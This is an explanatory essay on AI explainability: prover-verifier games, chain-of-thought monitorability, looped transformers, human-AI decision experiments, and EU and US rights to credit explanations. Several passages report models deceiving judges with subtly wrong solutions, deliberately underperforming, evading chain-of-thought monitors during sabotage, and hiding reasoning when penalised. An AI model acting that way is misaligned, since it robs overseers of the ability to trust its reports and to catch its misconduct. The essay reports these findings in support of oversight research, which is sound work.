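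Researchers at OpenAI studied legibility using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

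Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to keep the solutions legible. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power scores how likely each one is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover plays either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It should convince the verifier in both roles, using correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky.

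In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. At first, the sneaky prover easily finds wrong solutions that get high scores. The next verifier is trained on these solutions, so the same trick stops working and the sneaky prover takes longer to find another. The helpful prover has to write correct solutions that even a weak verifier can distinguish from incorrect ones.

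The reward depends on V, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role. For the helpful prover, the reward is

V, if V is above zero and the solution is correct

−V, if V is above zero and the solution is incorrect

−1, if V is zero or below

The sneaky prover's reward follows the same rule with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped. A helpful prover loses 0.5 for an incorrect solution with V = 0.5, and 1 for a correct but unconvincing solution. Although this penalises the correct solution more, a reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

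In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtle. In one problem, Tom and Jerry share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The sneaky solution shows every step, but it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounds this up to four gallons and has each of them paying $100.

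Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' model at 60% after training with a prover-verifier game and 80% after training for correctness alone. This 20-percentage-point difference is the legibility tax. OpenAI says the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone, which implies that the model started at around 40%.

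In return for the lost accuracy, people could check the final solutions as well as they could check the original model's. They also became faster and more accurate at checking as the rounds went on. This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from about 16,000 judgements by roughly 70 people. However, they were checking in a hurry, and someone with ten minutes per problem might be able to check the less legible solutions too.

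The game also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. In a ten-person pilot study, participants became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected this result, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month.

The size of the verifier also matters. The prover wrote repetitive nonsense when its verifier had a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the two were the same size.

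The loss in performance could be smaller or larger on other tasks, since Kirchner and colleagues used one set of easy problems. They think their estimate may be too pessimistic because the same text had to serve as the model's working and as an explanation for the reader. The method also needs problems with known answers, which a bank doesn't really have. It knows which borrowers repaid, but a sensible decision to lend sometimes ends in default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

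### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting a model work in whatever way is most accurate and training a second model to rewrite the result for readers. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness, then kept it fixed while a translator rewrote its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer in its "faithful" role, while in its "sneaky" role it was given the right answer and had to write a convincing argument for a wrong one.

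They tested the result on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the translator's advantage, because the ordinary game lost 34.7 points here, far more than the 20 that Kim and Lee attribute to the earlier experiment. They suggest that their prover may have done badly partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first.

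Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the texts became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that readers would find the mistakes in them.

The solver produces the answer before the translator starts, so the rewritten solution can't be the reason for that answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer, which is a much weaker condition than describing what produced it. The translator can follow the solver's steps or replace them with a different argument for the same conclusion, and the reward is the same if the verifier scores both equally.

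This may not matter in mathematics, because a valid proof shows that an answer is right no matter how the model found it. It matters more when the answer is wrong. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator had to write up those wrong answers as orderly solutions, leaving the verifier to detect the errors.

A rewritten explanation could do more harm to a loan applicant. If the solver refused her because of her religion, a translator could produce a clear post-hoc rationalisation about her debts. The bank would need to keep the solver's original text for auditors, although that text might not be faithful either.

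### The monitorability tax

Catching misconduct doesn't require a complete explanation. OpenAI uses the word monitorability for how well a monitor, often another language model, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Monitoring fails if the chain leaves out something the monitor needs, or if the monitor can't understand what is there.

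In its basic form, their measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of cheating that the monitor detects by the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the monitorability of models that scored equally well on standard tests. The researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used for initial training by a factor of about 100. They then trained all the models to reason about the same mathematics, science and programming problems, and varied how long each one reasoned.

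A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The researchers expected larger models to be harder to monitor because they do more calculation for each token, which leaves more room for reasoning that never appears in the text.

Matching the larger model in this way takes more computing power. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a token. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 tokens to reach a decision, and one with 10 billion needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. The large model performs about 40 trillion operations and the small one about 120 trillion, so the decision that is easier to monitor takes three times as much computation. This example is invented, and the real ratio depends on the models and the task.

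OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both this extra computation and a small loss of capability. A developer could instead use the same extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would give slightly better answers than the small model but a chain of thought that is harder to monitor. Choosing the small model therefore means giving up a little capability as well as using more computation.

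The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well. The tests also resembled the training problems, and the comparison doesn't include the time users wait for a longer chain of thought.

A monitor can sometimes get more information without changing the model. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially when the first chain of thought was short. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that a model wrote before replying. A bank could limit the extra computation by asking such questions only about decisions that look suspicious.

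### Reasoning without text

Developers can also let a model do more calculation before each token, so that it depends less on written steps. A looped transformer does this by running its internal lists of numbers through the same layers several times. With 50 layers and four loops, it can do as many steps in sequence as a 200-layer network while storing the parameters of only 50 layers. A more radical design could feed those internal numbers back into the model in place of words, leaving no readable text for some or all of its reasoning.

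A model's internal numbers can also carry more information than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, whereas the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. A model that has to write down its reasoning can pass on only a little of that state through each token, but people can read what it writes.

Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, looping lets models think longer before each token of the chain of thought, which seems to make them more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without a chain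 of thought, as does initial training that makes it better at predicting text. It is hard to say how much of Astra's ability comes from looping, because OpenAI also changed the training data and how it graded the model during training.

Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read how a model had reasoned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

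OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes Astra's system card, the safety report that comes with the model, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. Longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, but if Astra scored lower only because it wrote less, the difference should have disappeared at equal lengths.

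When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in some tests, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with METR's finding that models could rarely conceal their use of a clue when they had to write out steps to understand it.

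OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there will receive fewer of them even if it behaves no better.

The decline differs from OpenAI's finding in December 2025 that two large training runs that rewarded models for good results did not noticeably reduce monitorability. In a mid-2025 paper, according to Gizmodo, Pachocki, other OpenAI researchers and their co-authors had described the chain of thought as valuable for monitoring but "fragile". In November 2026, OpenAI found that rewarding models for good results, and training them on text written by other models, can increase their control over their chain of thought. The company now expects models to become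 harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although it measured only two imperfect proxies: what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control one.

The trend has partly continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both its chain of thought and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

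Developers can't safely fix this by rewarding chains of thought that look honest, because such rewards can make the reasoning less truthful. This happened in the OpenAI experiment described in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind on chains of thought.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward a close connection between the chain of thought and the output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

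I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is uncertainty in bits, as in the formula for leakage. If a model approves half of all loans, the mutual information between its chains of thought and its decisions is zero when the chains reveal nothing about the decisions, and one bit when every chain makes the decision certain.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models with deliberately degraded chains of thought, and the training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved models whose chains had not been degraded. A chain that contained only the word "reject" would earn the full bit, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the chain gives reasons for the decision. But monitors also became better at predicting unsafe behaviour from the new chains, which suggests the text had become more informative.

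## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A chain of thought that helps a monitor catch cheating is useful even if no customer reads it. But most explanations are meant for people, such as a loan officer who has to accept or overrule a model's recommendation. If explanations don't improve her decisions, the bank may have given up accuracy or computing power for nothing. Loan applicants, however, may have a legal right to reasons even if those reasons don't improve the bank's decisions.

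### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from one of four versions of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either all its weights or only its prediction. The versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

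The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About 250 saw each version, and another 250 had no model. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with a black-box eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model would have reduced their errors on ordinary apartments, where people with a model made larger errors than the model did alone.

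The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure on their screens corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

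The participants were online workers who judged one apartment at a time, and in the first two experiments they were paid $2.50 regardless of how well they did. The doctors who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model were checking the whole model for mistakes before anyone used it, which these experiments do not test. The experiments are better evidence against printing a model's weights beside every case and expecting a busy loan officer to notice the model's mistakes.

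### Agreeing with the AI

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. When Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked through them, they noticed that the AI would nearly always have done better without the people. Three of their examples:

| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
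| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

When the AI is this much better than its users, even a worthless explanation raises their accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the law school admission test.

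The AI was right about 84% of the reviews. Participants earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by always following the AI. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, so LIME's flaws are unlikely to be the main reason its highlights didn't help.

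On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would offset a loss of more than five points on the other eight. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level while people become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, even though catching them is the main reason to have a loan officer review its recommendations.

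Book reviews were an exception. There, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes in this task were obvious to people, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

The confidence score was also hard to improve on. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews it was less sure about, so participants already had a good idea of where to be careful. A bank can usually get such a score from its model with almost no extra work, though it has to check that higher confidence goes with fewer errors.

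Participants rated explanations more highly than their accuracy justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate. In Hase and Bansal's earlier tests, ratings also did not clearly predict how much explanations helped.

### Clinicians

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake, and experts might use explanations better. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

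In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The image explanations for these models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, which should have been a warning.

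Few clinicians seem to have taken it as one. They were right 73% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinician who sees a highlighted area still has to work out for herself that the model is using the patient's age, while other patients are waiting.

More favourable results may depend on the advice people received. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct. Explanations that merely made people trust the advice more would have produced the same result.

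### All the experiments together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments and compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation

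The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, a random result from the team would beat one from the better partner about 44% of the time. Teams gained when people were better than the AI at the task, and lost when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between teams that received explanations and teams that did not. They compared experiments that also differed in other ways, so their result does not rule out a benefit in some of them. Still, it agrees with the finding of Bansal and colleagues, who varied only the explanation.

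Newer AI systems have not yet closed the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis using AI agents that find new experiments, read them and add their results, with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, g was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

In Bansal and colleagues' table, people still do far better with an AI's help than without it. Their results are disappointing only in comparison with the AI on its own, and a bank or hospital may not be willing or allowed to use it that way.

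### When checking is cheaper than working it out

Suppose the AI's advice is wrong with probability p, accepting wrong advice costs an amount L, and checking costs c in time and effort. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

p × L > c

In the experiment on reviews, p was 0.16 and a correct answer earned five cents. Excluding the bonus, a perfect check was worth 0.8 cents, so participants had little financial reason to read carefully. An explanation can make checking more worthwhile only by lowering c. LIME's highlights barely lower it, because a reader still has to read the whole review to judge whether it is positive overall.

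By contrast, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but you can see at a glance whether a line drawn to the exit crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five experiments with 731 people, published in 2023. When the mazes were easy, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. When the mazes were hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake, which is consistent with the formula.

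Many useful tasks resemble the hard maze. A reader can follow a short proof that she couldn't have found, as people did with the more legible solutions in the prover-verifier games. A lawyer can look up a cited clause faster than she can search the contract for it.

Explanations let people check only part of a loan decision. No explanation can let a loan officer check today whether an applicant will repay. But if it gives the applicant's debt payments as 48% of income, the officer can compare that with the applicant's payslips in a minute. Explanations may therefore help the bank catch wrong inputs and broken rules, but do little to improve its forecasts of who will repay.

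### Fluent reasons

Language models write explanations that are easy to read but not always easy to check. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same with LIME five years earlier. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

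Both exceptions fit the idea about how much effort checking takes. A source gives the reader somewhere to look, and she can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. If a model became better at avoiding contradictions without becoming more truthful, the reader would lose that second way to catch mistakes.

Physicians may benefit more from a chain of thought than laypeople do. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised radiology experiment with 101 physicians. One group had no help, one saw a standard answer from a language model, one saw a comparison of several possible diagnoses, and one saw a chain of thought. According to an earlier version of the study, the physicians who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate. Their diagnoses were about 12% more accurate than those made without help and about 7% more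 accurate than those made with the standard answer.

That is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in words, but each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the smaller difference is uncertain. One possible reason for the benefit is that a radiologist can compare each step with the image. A loan applicant who reads a chain of thought about why she was refused has no comparable evidence to check it against.

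### The right to an explanation in Europe

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reasons for it, even if explanations don't make anyone's decisions more accurate. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or wrong decision if they have no idea why it was made.

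The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case of this kind in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and she wanted to know what that entitled her to.

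The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, adds that the company can't simply refuse by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

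The Court did not require an interpretable model. It held that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. Even a bank with a fully readable GAM would therefore have to do more than send her the curves. The Court also suggested that a company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can compute such a counterfactual even for a black box. But the words "actually applied" do require faithfulness to the model, so a plausible explanation based on her debts would not be enough if the score had depended on her address.

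Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. When a company or public body bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, a person affected by it can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

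The date from which an applicant can use the Article 86 right is less clear, but on the plain text it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas the European Commission's page on *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, under remedies. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* has no separate date for Article 86.

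A bank could answer that the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so no credit model counts as high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already exists. The law's wording gives some support to both arguments.

Another amended provision may matter more in the long run. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers the companies that operate it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a bank keep an old credit model exempt from Article 86 for years by not making significant changes to its design. The right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

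Article 86 doesn't require an interpretable model either. A bank must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, which it can often do without tracing the whole calculation. Günther and colleagues doubt whether post-hoc explanations would satisfy the article because of what those explanations contain, and their doubt applies to a bank that provides only SHAP values.

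### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it would look odd to her.

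The duty is narrower than the European ones in some respects. The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Debts too high in relation to income" can be a sufficient reason, even if the lender doesn't say what level would have been acceptable.

For credit scores, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose she has 10 points for debts and 12 for credit history:

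| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Credit history | 12 | 26 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 12 points short on debts and 14 on credit history, so credit history ranks first among the reasons. Compared with those who just passed, she is 10 points short on debts and six on credit history, so debts rank first. Both rankings are correct for the same scorecard. For a score that adds up points, comparing her with all applicants gives the same ranking as SHAP with all applicants as the baseline.

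This is why a readable model makes the duty easier to meet, though one isn't required. A lender can read the shortfalls directly from a scorecard, but has to estimate them with a black box. If an attribution wrongly assigns the effect of debts to income, the notice could contain a false reason. A bank would run a greater risk if it copied the reasons from a language model's explanation of its own decision, because the explanation might omit the factor that changed the decision, as Claude Sonnet 4's explanations usually did with religion.
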